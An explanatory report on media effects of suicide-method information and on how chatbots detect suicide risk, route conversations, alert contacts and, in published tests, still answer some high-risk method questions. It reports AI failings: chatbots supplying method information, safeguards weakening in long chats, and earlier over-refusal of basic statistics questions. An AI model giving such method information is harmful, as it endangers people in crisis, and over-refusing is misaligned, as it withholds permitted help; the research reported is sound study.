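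The best summary of later work is *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis, which pools results from separate studies. In the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, total suicides rose by 13%. Where the reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. General reporting about suicide had no detectable effect, though the researchers could not rule out an effect from some kinds of report.

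The studies can't separate the effect of method details from the other effects of a celebrity's suicide, although the 30% figure is often cited as evidence about method information. People identify with the celebrity, grieve, and may come to see suicide as a normal response to trouble. These influences would increase suicides even if no report mentioned a method, and imitation of the celebrity could explain why deaths by the same method increase most.

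Studies of celebrity suicides provide some evidence against pure substitution. *Suicides Spiked After Death of Robin Williams*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, reported that in the five months after the actor's death in 2014, US suicides by the same method rose by 32% and suicides by all other methods rose by 3%. If people had simply switched methods, deaths by other methods should have fallen. But effects vary widely between cases. *The Werther Effect of Two Celebrity Suicides* compared two deaths in South Korea less than a year apart. Suicides rose by 62% in the three weeks after an actress died, compared with the three weeks before. After a former president died, they rose by 5%, which could be due to chance.

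Studies of a new method as it spread seem more relevant because many readers would not have known of the method. In Taiwan, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2013) found that each additional newspaper report about the new method was associated with 16% more deaths by that method the next day, while reports about other methods showed no such link. However, *Media effects on suicide methods* (Cheng, Chen and Yip, 2017) found comparable copycat effects for new and established methods in Hong Kong, so copycat effects may not depend on a method being new.

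*Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011) examined whether new methods add to the total number of suicides. It studied three periods in which a rare method became common, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan. Among men, total suicides rose in all three, by 23% to 71%. Among women, they rose in two periods and fell by 46% in the third, when the new method remained uncommon among them. In Taiwan, suicides had been rising since 1992, seven years before use of the new method began to increase rapidly, and the trend did not change at that point. Thomas and colleagues could not tell whether the method caused additional deaths or replaced deaths by other methods.

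If media reports cause deaths, better reports should prevent some. In 1987, Austrian suicide-prevention specialists persuaded newspapers to stop or reduce their coverage of one method, and Sonneck and colleagues (1994) found that deaths by that method in Vienna fell by 75% and stayed low for five years. This is the most encouraging result for supporters of withholding information, although it isn't certain that the change in coverage caused the fall. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies from 11 countries and found that articles were 33% more likely to leave out the method after guidelines appeared. Only three studies measured suicides, and their combined estimate was a 3% fall, with a plausible range from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. Guidelines clearly changed what journalists wrote, but three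 studies are too few to show whether fewer people died.

### The New York study

The closest thing to a test of method information by itself is a study by Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In March 1991, a US organisation that campaigned for voluntary euthanasia published a manual for people with terminal illnesses. It became a bestseller, so many people who were not dying could read it too. The researchers examined suicides in New York City in the year after publication, aiming to separate the effect of publicity about methods from the effect of news about actual suicides, which earlier research had studied.

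Deaths by a method the manual recommended rose substantially, but deaths by other methods and the city's overall suicide rate did not change significantly.

In a 1994 study in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, the same group compared suicides across the United States in 1991 with those in 1990. Deaths by one recommended method rose 30.8%, from 334 to 437, and deaths by another rose 5.4%, from 3,143 to 3,314. Total suicides again did not change. The researchers said they could not conclusively prove that the book was responsible.

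A rise in deaths by the recommended methods suggests that readers used what they had read, but only a rise in total suicides would show that the book caused additional deaths. People who oppose withholding information can reasonably argue that the book may have changed the methods people used but not the number who died.

But the unchanged total doesn't rule out additional deaths. The two recommended methods together accounted for 274 more deaths in 1991 than in 1990. The US then had roughly 31,000 suicides a year, so even if all of those deaths were additional, the total would have risen by less than 1%. Two yearly totals of that size typically differ by about 250 through chance alone. The national figures are therefore consistent with complete substitution, but also with the book having caused a couple of hundred deaths. A small change would be even harder to detect in New York's total,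 because New York had far fewer suicides than the whole country.

### Searching online before an attempt

Internet search data has mostly not produced better evidence, because researchers usually have only totals, such as how often people in a country searched for a phrase in a given year. They cannot see whether the people who searched were the people who died. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues left studies based on these totals out of their meta-analysis because search counts don't separate people looking for help from people looking for pro-suicide material.

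Paul and colleagues show how hard the totals are to interpret. In Germany, deaths by one group of methods rose from 184 in 2007 to 537 in 2015, and searches for a related phrase rose and fell with them. The correlations were strong, from 0.75 to 0.93 depending on age and sex, where 1 is a perfect match. But searches for the word "depression" correlated about as well, and searches about suicide methods in general correlated negatively in every age and sex group. With only nine yearly figures, any two things that rose over the period will appear connected. Paul and colleagues say their design does not permit a causal conclusion. During the same years, total suicides rose by 1.7% a year among women and did not change significantly among men.

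### Stories that may protect

Information about suicide can also help people. Scotti Requena and colleagues cite studies in which stories of coping and recovery reduced suicides and suicidal thinking. They also describe a song, named after a US crisis line's phone number, that substantially increased calls to it. They point out that a rise in calls for help is easier to observe than an imitative suicide that never happened.

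This evidence suggests that what an AI system offers in place of method details may matter. It doesn't show that a chatbot's own encouragement to stay alive would have the same effect as a recovery story, which tells the reader that a real person felt suicidal and survived. A chatbot can only pass on other people's recovery stories.

### If the information is available anyway

Some evidence supports the objection that refusing to give method information achieves little because it is easy to find elsewhere. Paul and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2014 more than half of the English-language websites returned by suicide-related searches gave factual method information, three times the share in 2007.

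The media studies offer some evidence that reports about a method can lead to deaths even when the method is already widely known. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues excluded new methods that had accounted for less than 5% of suicides, so the 30% increase they found was for methods already in use, which most adults had presumably heard of. People seem to have acted because the reports brought a method to mind at a bad moment, not because they had just learned of it.

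However, the best evidence that familiar information can harm applies least well to the people who ask for it. If the harm comes from bringing a method to mind, the effect may be much smaller for someone who has typed a request for one, since they are already thinking about it. A newspaper puts a method in front of thousands of people who were not looking for it, whereas a chatbot exposes people in this way only if it raises the subject unprompted.

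A better argument for refusal is that a chatbot differs from a web page in ways that matter. Its speed would matter if crises are brief, and its tailored answers could clear up the confusion or practical doubts that might have made someone put off an attempt. People may also trust it more than an anonymous web page because it is fluent and has been right about other things. Many people in crisis are ambivalent and afraid, and a chatbot can calm that fear without questioning their decision, which removes something that was keeping them alive.

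These mechanisms are plausible, but no study has yet measured how much any of them adds to the risk. They imply that a chatbot adds little to what a search engine offers when it repeats a single well-known fact, but may add a great deal when it answers a series of follow-up questions from the same distressed person.

### What we know about chatbots, and how to learn more

In a review published in August 2026, Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affected their suicide risk, willingness to seek help or use of treatment. Most research tests how chatbots reply to invented messages. This can show whether a system gives out method information, but not what readers do with it.

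In one survey of adult students who used an AI companion, 3% said it had stopped them from attempting suicide, but nobody knows what they would have done without it.

Case reports and lawsuits have the opposite bias, since they begin with a death. They can show that a harm is possible, and a full chat log may reveal a fault that no test had found. But calculating how often the harm occurs would require knowing how many people had similar conversations and lived, and how many of those who died would have died anyway. Lawsuits also leave out conversations that helped, because families sue when they believe a chatbot did harm. ChatGPT has so many users at risk of suicide that some would die even if it reduced the risk for all of them.

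Zuromski and colleagues propose recruiting adolescents at high risk, for example from hospital wards, and sending them short surveys several times a day about their mood, suicidal thoughts and contact with other people or chatbots. Participants could share their chatbot transcripts or use a version of a public model that the researchers run themselves. Together, the surveys and transcripts would show whether suicidal thoughts tend to worsen after certain kinds of reply or whether people turn to chatbots when they already feel worse. A single survey cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

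Such a study would be far too small to measure deaths, though it could measure thoughts and perhaps attempts. If, to use invented numbers, five in every 1,000 high-risk users died by suicide each year and a better safeguard reduced this to four, researchers would need about 70,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Only developers have that many users, and they already change their safeguards on known dates. If they introduced a change in some regions before others and let independent researchers compare the regions' death records, they would create the kind of natural experiment from which we have learned most about physical means. A small effect would not be visible in regional totals, just as it was not visible in the national total in 1991, so researchers would probably also need a secure way to link individual users' records to deaths. That would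 require strong privacy protections, because some users may have confided in a chatbot so that nobody else would know.

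## How AI systems detect risk and decide what to answer

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all publish rules against helping users harm themselves, and they use several safeguards together because any single one will miss some cases. Much of this is recent. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions. But according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigations team at first looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

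### One message, layer by layer

Suppose a woman has been talking to a chatbot for weeks about losing her job. One night she writes that her family would be better off without her, and asks how she could end her life. Her message both discloses suicidal thoughts and requests information about methods. Companies don't fully describe how their systems process such a message, and the order of the checks differs between products, but a large consumer chatbot has most of the following layers.

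OpenAI decides part of how its models respond in advance, in a written policy called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. A model that follows the Model Spec normally does what developers and users ask. However, OpenAI (2025) gives self-harm instructions as an example of the harm a model can do by obeying, and makes exceptions for categories of request that call for refusal or safe completion.

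A policy affects the reply only if training has changed how the model behaves. Anthropic trains Claude with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate replies. The company decides what is appropriate partly from people's feedback and partly from data based on its own idea of Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. A model trained this way will usually, but not always, decline to give the woman a method, acknowledge how bad things are and encourage her to contact someone.

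The app also gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. A company can rewrite this prompt far more quickly than it can retrain a model. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it reported that the models had got worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that it had largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt on claude.ai. In its reports on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also credits that prompt with improving how harmful requests are handled. Companies that use the models through an API have to write their own system prompts.

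Classifiers check the conversation separately from the chatbot's own judgement. One may check the user's messages, and another may check the chatbot's replies, which can catch a harmful answer to a question that looked harmless. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says ChatGPT automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as breaking the rules, with stronger protections for minors and people who have not logged in. A classifier typically produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the system acts. OpenAI admitted that some content had got through because the classifier rated it as less serious than it was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

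The system may also pass the woman's message to a different model. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently.

She may then see a crisis banner. In Claude, a separate detection system triggers it, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. The banner offers local helplines and a safety-planning tool from the nonprofit Koko. She can dismiss it, and it won't appear again for about two hours. Anthropic doesn't send her conversation to the helpline or to Koko, so she will have to explain her situation again to whoever answers.

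Human reviewers see only a small share of conversations. They might read this one if she had asked ChatGPT to alert a friend in an emergency, but otherwise she may well deal only with software. Flagged content can still influence later conversations, because Anthropic uses the harmful outputs it detects to correct its training and system prompts.

### What the categories cover

A classifier can only apply the labels its developer has chosen. OpenAI's moderation tool for outside developers has a general self-harm category and two narrower ones. "Self-harm/intent" covers speakers who say they are harming themselves or mean to, and "self-harm/instructions" covers advice on how to do it. These roughly match the distinction between disclosure and method information, which is useful because the two call for different actions. The woman's message should score highly for intent, which is a reason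 to offer support, while a high instructions score is a reason to block a reply. But the instructions label also covers text that encourages self-harm, so a developer can't tell from the label whether a reply explained how to die or urged someone to.

Meta's Llama Guard has a single category for the subject, "Suicide & Self-Harm". According to Saltz and Leibowicz, it lets developers block responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" self-harm. The category is enough for deciding whether to show a reply, but it is less useful for deciding what to say to a user who discloses suicidal thoughts, because a disclosure by itself doesn't enable, encourage or endorse self-harm.

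Anthropic uses broader criteria. According to its published protocol, its detection system also looks for people who want to help someone else in distress, and for fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. A flag therefore means that crisis resources might be useful. The user may be worried about someone else or writing fiction, so counting flags would greatly overstate the number of suicidal users.

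### What five companies document

The entries for Google, Meta and xAI below come from a February 2026 comparison by Saltz and Leibowicz, so those companies may have changed their systems since. The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI also draw on the companies' own documents.

| Company | Written rule | Detection and response | Younger users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Commits to preventing content that promotes or facilitates suicide | Classifier triggers a banner; model offers support and points to human help | Adults only; closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors |
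| Google (Gemini) | Bars outputs that assist "dangerous activities", including self-harm | Filter redirects likely cases to crisis information without continuing the conversation | Parental controls for those aged 13 and under |
| Meta (Llama) | Bars use of its models for suicide or self-harm | Llama Guard can block replies, if the outside developer turns it on | Separate safety approach for teenagers |
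| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Requires refusal or safe completion | Blocks some replies, changes model, shows helplines, suggests calming exercises | Stricter content rules and parental alerts |
| xAI (Grok) | Treats self-harm as a "critical harm" and bars helping with it | Shares crisis resources, reportedly inconsistently | Minimum age of 13; a children's mode |

The companies agree on withholding instructions and giving people a helpline. They differ most on whether to continue the conversation. Google's documented approach is to end it, at least for the messages its filter rates most likely to concern self-harm, while Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to keep offering support. Saltz and Leibowicz found no comparable policy from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

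A documented safeguard may not work as described, and outsiders can only partly check it. Common Sense Media (2026), a US group that rates technology for families, found that Claude did show crisis resources when the group's testers signalled self-harm. Outsiders can see a banner appear, but they can't see the score that triggered it, the threshold, or how many people in a similar state saw no banner.

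### Safe completion and plain refusal

Developers used to train models largely to decide whether a request was acceptable, and then to answer or refuse. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions, which teaches the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits. The model has to assess the answer it is about to give as well as the user's request.

A novelist might ask a model for a chapter in which a man learns that his sister has died by suicide, including a precise account of how she died. If the model simply refused, it would say it can't help with suicide and give a helpline number. The novelist would have no chapter and would learn only that the subject is forbidden. A safe completion could begin with the phone call to the brother, then follow him as he drives to his parents' house and meets neighbours who don't know what to say. It would leave out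 how the sister died and tell the novelist about the omission. If the novelist then said that the sister represented himself, the model could stop writing the chapter and talk to him.

Making an answer vaguer often doesn't make it safer when the subject is suicide methods, though it can with many other subjects. Even a general remark about which method is more likely to be fatal is method information. The safe part of the answer has to be about something else, such as the characters in a story, the law, the warning signs or how the user is feeling. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for suicide instructions, move to a safer response and show local crisis resources. For the woman who asked how to end her life, this means ChatGPT would refuse to discuss methods but keep talking with her about everything else.

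A safe completion is harder to get right than a refusal because a longer reply has more room for harmful details. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5's replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should be in what it calls harm-reduction contexts, where the aim is to make risky behaviour less dangerous. A partly helpful answer is also harder for a classifier to judge than a blank refusal.

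### Why one message is often not enough

Suppose a man asks how long his dog would be all right with a neighbour. He may be going on holiday, going into hospital, or thinking of suicide and worrying about the dog. No classifier can determine which from that sentence alone. Anthropic says that users' intentions are often ambiguous, and when it tests Claude it sorts messages into those that are clearly concerning, those that are harmless, and a group in between, which includes fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress.

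Saltz and Leibowicz list less direct signs that clinicians and researchers look for, such as talk of being a burden or feeling cut off from other people, and more frequent use of personal pronouns. These are weak evidence, since many people who feel lonely or useless are not suicidal. They are stronger evidence when several appear together, but that may take days.

A system can look for signs of risk in a single message, a whole conversation, several conversations, everything on the account, or information from outside the chatbot. Looking more widely gives the system more evidence but requires the company to keep and examine more of what people have told it. An ambiguous message might be easy to understand if the system could also read what the person wrote earlier, though the person may not expect it to.

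Long conversations also make it harder for the model to respond well. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that parts of its safety training could weaken as a conversation grew, so a model that first recommended a helpline might much later give an answer that broke the company's rules. Anthropic's account of one of its tests suggests that one reason is that a model reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change direction. The model may therefore be least likely to act on evidence of risk late in a conversation, when that evidence is clearest.

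### Carrying a warning into the next conversation

In May 2026 OpenAI described a partial remedy called safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note when a conversation contains something relevant to a serious risk. The system keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only if a serious safety concern arises later. OpenAI says the notes are not a general memory of the user. Mental health professionals advised on when the model should write them and how long the system should consider them.

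The woman who lost her job might start a new chat the next morning and ask how to give away her belongings, which on its own looks like just a practical question. If the model had a note about the night before, it could ask how she is and be more careful with whatever she asks next.

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations that it had built to resemble high-risk situations. In suicide and self-harm cases, the rate of safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations. Across separate conversations, it improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

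OpenAI didn't give the rates before or after, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 60 safe responses in every 100 to 90, leaving ten failures, or from 20 to 30, leaving seventy. But no model can respond safely more than 100% of the time, so a 50% improvement means that the earlier rate was at most two-thirds, and the model must have failed at least a third of these tests before the update. By the same reasoning, it must have failed at least 28% of the tests that ran across conversations. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the earlier results were even worse.

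Those failure rates don't apply to ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the cases for their difficulty. The gains also don't show how often the system now treats a harmless user as a risk. In everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. That is reassuring about the average user, but harm to a small number of people wrongly marked as a risk would barely affect the result. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. With an average of 4.34, some summaries could still be seriously wrong, and users can't correct a summary if they don't know what it contains.

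### Most alarms are false

Suicidal conversations are rare, which made OpenAI's estimate of their number uncertain and is an even bigger problem for a system that has to act on each one. If a system has 800 million weekly users and OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is exactly right, 1.2 million of them are at risk. A hypothetical classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be better than many medical tests. It would flag 95% of the people at risk and correctly leave 99% of everyone else unflagged.

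| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At risk | 1.14 million | 0.06 million | 1.2 million |
| Not at risk | 7.99 million | 790.81 million | 798.8 million |
| All users | 9.13 million | 790.87 million | 800 million |

Only 1.14 million of the 9.13 million flags are correct, or about one in eight. The classifier wrongly flags just 1% of the people who are not at risk, but that group is so large that the people wrongly flagged outnumber those who are at risk. For half the flags to be correct, specificity would have to rise from 99% to about 99.86%.

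Whether a flag that is right one time in eight is good enough depends on the response it triggers. Let *p* be the chance that a flag is right, *B* the benefit of the response to someone at risk, and *C* its harm to someone who is not. The response does more good than harm on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. With *p* at one in eight, the benefit has to be more than seven times the harm. A banner easily meets this standard, since seven people lose a second dismissing it and the eighth may call a helpline. Anthropic says it would rather offer support that someone doesn't need than miss a person who could use it. Sending police to eight homes to reach one person at risk is much harder to justify, and the visit may not help that person.

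A company could reserve drastic responses for the clearest cases by raising the threshold. Suppose this cut sensitivity to 50% but raised specificity to 99.99%. About 88% of the flags would then be right, but the system would miss 600,000 people at risk instead of 60,000. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for showing a banner and a very high one for any response that involves other people.

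Human reviewers can remove many false alarms, but only if the classifier sends them few enough flags to review. At a hypothetical five minutes per flag, 9.13 million flags would take about 760,000 hours, a full working week for 19,000 people. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Like clinicians, reviewers can confirm that someone has talked about suicide, but not that the person will attempt it.

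The example is simpler than reality. A system that checks every message has many chances each week to flag the same harmless user, which makes false alarms more common. But a message that states a plan and a time is much stronger evidence of risk than the average flagged message, and it would be wrong to treat the two alike.

### Age prediction and parental alerts

Companies apply stricter rules to teenagers, and the simplest way to identify them is to ask. OpenAI applies extra protections to users who say at sign-up that they are under 18, including more care with self-harm and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Anthropic requires users to confirm that they are adults, and reviews the account if someone mentions being younger. Both methods rely on the user telling the truth at some point.

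Age prediction instead estimates a user's age from other clues. Anthropic has said it is developing a classifier for subtle signs in conversation that a user is underage. In October 2026 OpenAI said it was working to apply its stricter limits on information about violence to anyone it predicts is under 18, even if nothing in their chats suggests violent intent (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026).

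Age prediction can mistake minors for adults and adults for minors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors and the system classifies 90% of each group correctly. It would identify 90 minors, miss ten, and treat 90 adults as minors. Misclassifying an adult does little harm when the request is about suicide methods if the company withholds that information from everyone. It matters more for other subjects, and for an adult who has to hand over proof of age to get the normal service back.

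ChatGPT can notify a parent when it detects that a teenager is in acute distress, but only if the two have linked their accounts, because predicting a user's age doesn't identify her parents. Axios pointed out that persuading teenagers to link their accounts could be difficult. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that alerts had failed to arrive even when accounts were linked. The same month, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after extensive testing (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

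Parents are responsible for a child's safety and can sit with her, take her to a doctor or make the home safer, which is a good reason to alert them. But some teenagers are in distress because of what happens at home, and an alert could expose them to more of it. A system that reads only the chat may be unable to distinguish these cases.

### Trusted contacts

Since May 2026, adult ChatGPT users have been able to choose another adult whom ChatGPT may alert. The contact has a week to accept the invitation. If the monitoring system detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small trained team then reviews the case and aims to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them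 to check in with the user. OpenAI doesn't share the transcript with the contact.

This design addresses several of the problems above. The user agreed to it in advance, a person checks the flag, and a false alarm leads to an awkward phone call from a friend. It is also closer to a warm handoff than giving the user a phone number is, because someone the user knows makes the call.

An hour can be a long time in a crisis, and the feature protects only people who set it up beforehand. NPR's reporter had trouble finding it (Chatterjee, 2026, *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*), and setting it up may be too much for someone already in crisis. People who feel they have nobody to name, including some of those at greatest risk, can't use it. OpenAI could fix the setup problem fairly cheaply by offering the feature to everyone while they are well, for example when they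 open an account.

### Whether to call emergency services

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might tell the police about an imminent threat to other people but was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred such cases to the police. OpenAI has since reported making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It gave the figure in a post about violence, without a breakdown, so it is unclear whether any referral concerned a person at risk of suicide.

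The case for calling for help is strongest when a person has said what they will do and when, and has told nobody else. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, told ChatGPT that she was thinking of suicide but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend, Chatterjee reported for NPR. Axios noted that a human therapist would have had to report the danger. A company that reads such a message and does nothing has information that the person's family would desperately want.

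But Rottenberg hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist. The fears that keep some people from calling a helpline also lead some to hide suicidal thoughts, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that emergency intervention can be especially dangerous for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. If chatbots called the police, some of these people would stop confiding in chatbots too, and the company could no longer offer them a milder intervention. Nobody knows how many people would stop confiding or how many lives the calls would save, so neither side can show that its policy would lead to fewer deaths.

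Privacy is a weaker argument against human review than OpenAI makes it sound. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked documents, reported that people read users' ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that these chats can include sensitive personal information. A company that lets staff or contractors read chats for that purpose can't easily object to a trained reviewer reading one to prevent a death. It can reasonably object to sending the police, because a police visit affects the user in ways that a reviewer reading the chat doesn't.

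The case for calling is therefore strongest when the danger is specific and immediate, a trained person has read the conversation, and milder steps have failed or there is no time for them. It is stronger still if the user agreed to it in advance, as with a trusted contact. Even then, the company may not know where the user is. Far more people say they feel hopeless or wish they were dead, and for them, false alarms and the fear of being reported are strong reasons not to call.

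Sam Altman has said that OpenAI relies on expert guidance, but that experts are unsure how best to handle these crises. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, rejected that answer in October 2026. Reiley wants OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died. Those conversations could show which warning signs appeared and how long before the death, though researchers would also need the conversations of people who wrote similar things and lived.

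## How often chatbots still give method information

In tests, the large companies' chatbot apps rarely answer the questions about suicide that clinicians consider most dangerous. They answer about half of the questions rated one step less dangerous, and the same models usually answer both kinds more often through an API. Outsiders don't know how often people receive method information in real conversations.

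### The 2025 baseline

The most useful tests come from RAND, a US research organisation. Ryan McBain and colleagues there wrote 30 questions about suicide and asked three psychiatrists and ten psychologists to rate the risk, from very low to very high, that a direct answer to each would help someone die by suicide. The team then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times and published the results in August 2025. They counted a response as direct if it gave specific information or guidance on the question, but not if it refused or only pointed to a helpline.

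ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never gave a direct response to a very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Between those levels, their responses largely didn't follow the clinicians' risk ratings. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) found that the odds of a direct response to low-, medium- and high-risk questions were not statistically different from the odds for very-low-risk ones. ChatGPT answered high-risk questions slightly more often than low-risk ones (78% against 73%), according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries*. Gemini answered far fewer questions than the other two at every other risk level and declined even basic ones about suicide statistics.

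### The same questions in 2026

In March 2026, Jonathan Cantor, McBain and colleagues put the same 30 questions to five newer models: GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. They asked each model every question 100 times in the web version of the company's consumer app and 100 times through an API, for 30,000 responses in total. They published the results in October as *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. GPT-4o mini, an older language model, labelled each response as direct or not, and its labels matched human raters' on 96% of a sample of 300.

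| Clinicians' risk rating | Number of questions | Direct responses through APIs | Direct responses in apps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | 4 | 100% | 99.1% |
| Low | 5 | almost 100% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 10 | 87.3% | 70.9% |
| High | 5 | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| Very high | 6 | 24.8% | 4.6% |

The newer models follow the clinicians' ratings better than the 2025 chatbots did, since they respond directly less often at each higher risk level. But while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave no direct responses in 1,800 attempts at the very-high-risk questions in 2025, the same three companies' apps gave 121 in 2026.

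After allowing for differences between questions and models, Cantor and colleagues estimated that the odds of a direct response were about 11 times higher through an API than in an app. Their API tests used no system prompt or added safety filters, so the API figures roughly reflect the effect of the models' own training. That training clearly has some effect, because direct responses fell from 100% at the bottom of the scale to about 25% at the top. Much of the remaining protection comes from what the company adds in its app.

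The gap matters most to people who don't know which model they are talking to. Cantor and colleagues give the example of a child who tells a video game character about suicidal thoughts. The game's developer has connected the character to a language model but hasn't built in any response to a crisis. A developer who writes some safety instructions will probably get results between the two columns of the table. Anthropic and xAI publish the system prompts they use in their apps, so a small developer can see how those companies handle the subject. OpenAI and Meta had not disclosed theirs when the study appeared.

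### Exceptions to the pattern

Gemini's app gave direct responses slightly more often than its API, 76.7% of the time against 71.0% over all 30 questions. The difference was larger on high-risk questions, with 426 direct responses out of 500 in the app and 324 through the API. Cantor and colleagues found that Google's default API filter did not cause the difference. Google seems to have corrected the over-refusal of 2025, since Gemini now answers questions about statistics almost every time, but the app also answers many questions it should decline.

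ChatGPT's app was more restrictive than its API overall, but it gave 35 direct responses to very-high-risk questions in 600 attempts, while the API gave one. Claude had the widest gap in the other direction, with 289 direct responses to these questions from its API and none from its app. Yet Claude's app answered three of the five high-risk questions every time, so a chatbot that gives no direct responses at one risk level may still give them at a lower one.

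The APIs' overall rate of direct responses to very-high-risk questions was 24.8%, but the rate varied widely by question and model. All 743 direct responses were to three of the six questions, and the other three got none in 1,500 attempts. Across the 30 combinations of five models and six questions, the API never answered directly in 21, and in seven it did so at least 90 times out of 100.

Most of these failures are therefore repeatable, so developers should be able to find and fix them fairly easily. Rare failures are harder to find. ChatGPT's app gave a direct response to one very-high-risk question only four times in 100, so a tester who asked once would almost certainly have recorded a refusal.

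About two-thirds of the direct responses to high- and very-high-risk questions also referred the user to a crisis line or a mental health professional, but these replies still included the method information.

### When a direct response does no harm

Of all 30,000 responses, 69.8% were direct. This figure does not measure how often responses were dangerous, because many of the questions deserve a direct answer. For example, someone who asks how to help a suicidal friend should get advice, and all five models gave it every time by both routes.

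Clinicians gave a medium risk rating to a question from someone who says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. Four of the apps gave a direct response at least 90 times out of 100, while Grok's app never did. Some of Grok's replies may still have included a helpline number, because the study does not count a reply that only redirects the user as direct. A low rate of direct responses can be a fault when someone is asking for help, so the overall rate across all questions is a poor measure of safety.

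Four of the five questions in the high-risk group ask for method information. The fifth is about whether suicide can be justified, and a reply that argued firmly against it would count as direct. Without that question, the rate of direct responses in this group rises to 86% through APIs and 56% in apps.

The study's best single measure of method information is how often the models responded directly to 11 questions about carrying out a suicide or how likely a method is to be fatal. They did so 47.7% of the time through APIs and 23.9% of the time in apps. Cantor and colleagues regard this group of questions as the main safety concern. Some other questions in the study also touch on methods, and these figures don't include them.

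Directness is also a crude measure of harm. A one-word answer and a page of explanation each count as one direct response, although the page could be far more useful to someone planning an attempt. The study did not grade how dangerous the responses were, so it can't show whether the newer models give more or less detail when they answer.

### What single questions in English leave out

People in crisis rarely begin with a neatly worded question in a new chat. Cantor and colleagues suppressed the apps' memory where they could and sent one message at a time, which made the comparison fair but removed the history a real user would bring. Earlier messages about despair could make a model's next answer more cautious, but safeguards can also weaken as a conversation grows.

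The averages also depend on the 30 questions used, and would differ with another set or another language. The comparison between apps and APIs is more reliable because both received the same questions. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the gap between them. The labelling model agreed with the human raters on 90% of high-risk questions, its lowest agreement rate, while apps and APIs differed by almost 32 percentage points on those questions.

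The results also become outdated quickly. By the time the study appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Companies can also change an app's instructions or filters without announcing it, so repeating a test a month later may give a different result even if the model's name is the same.

### Developers' tests of their own models

Developers test their models before release and publish some of the results in system cards, reports on a model's abilities and risks. Developers can run tests that outsiders can't, including tests based on real conversations.

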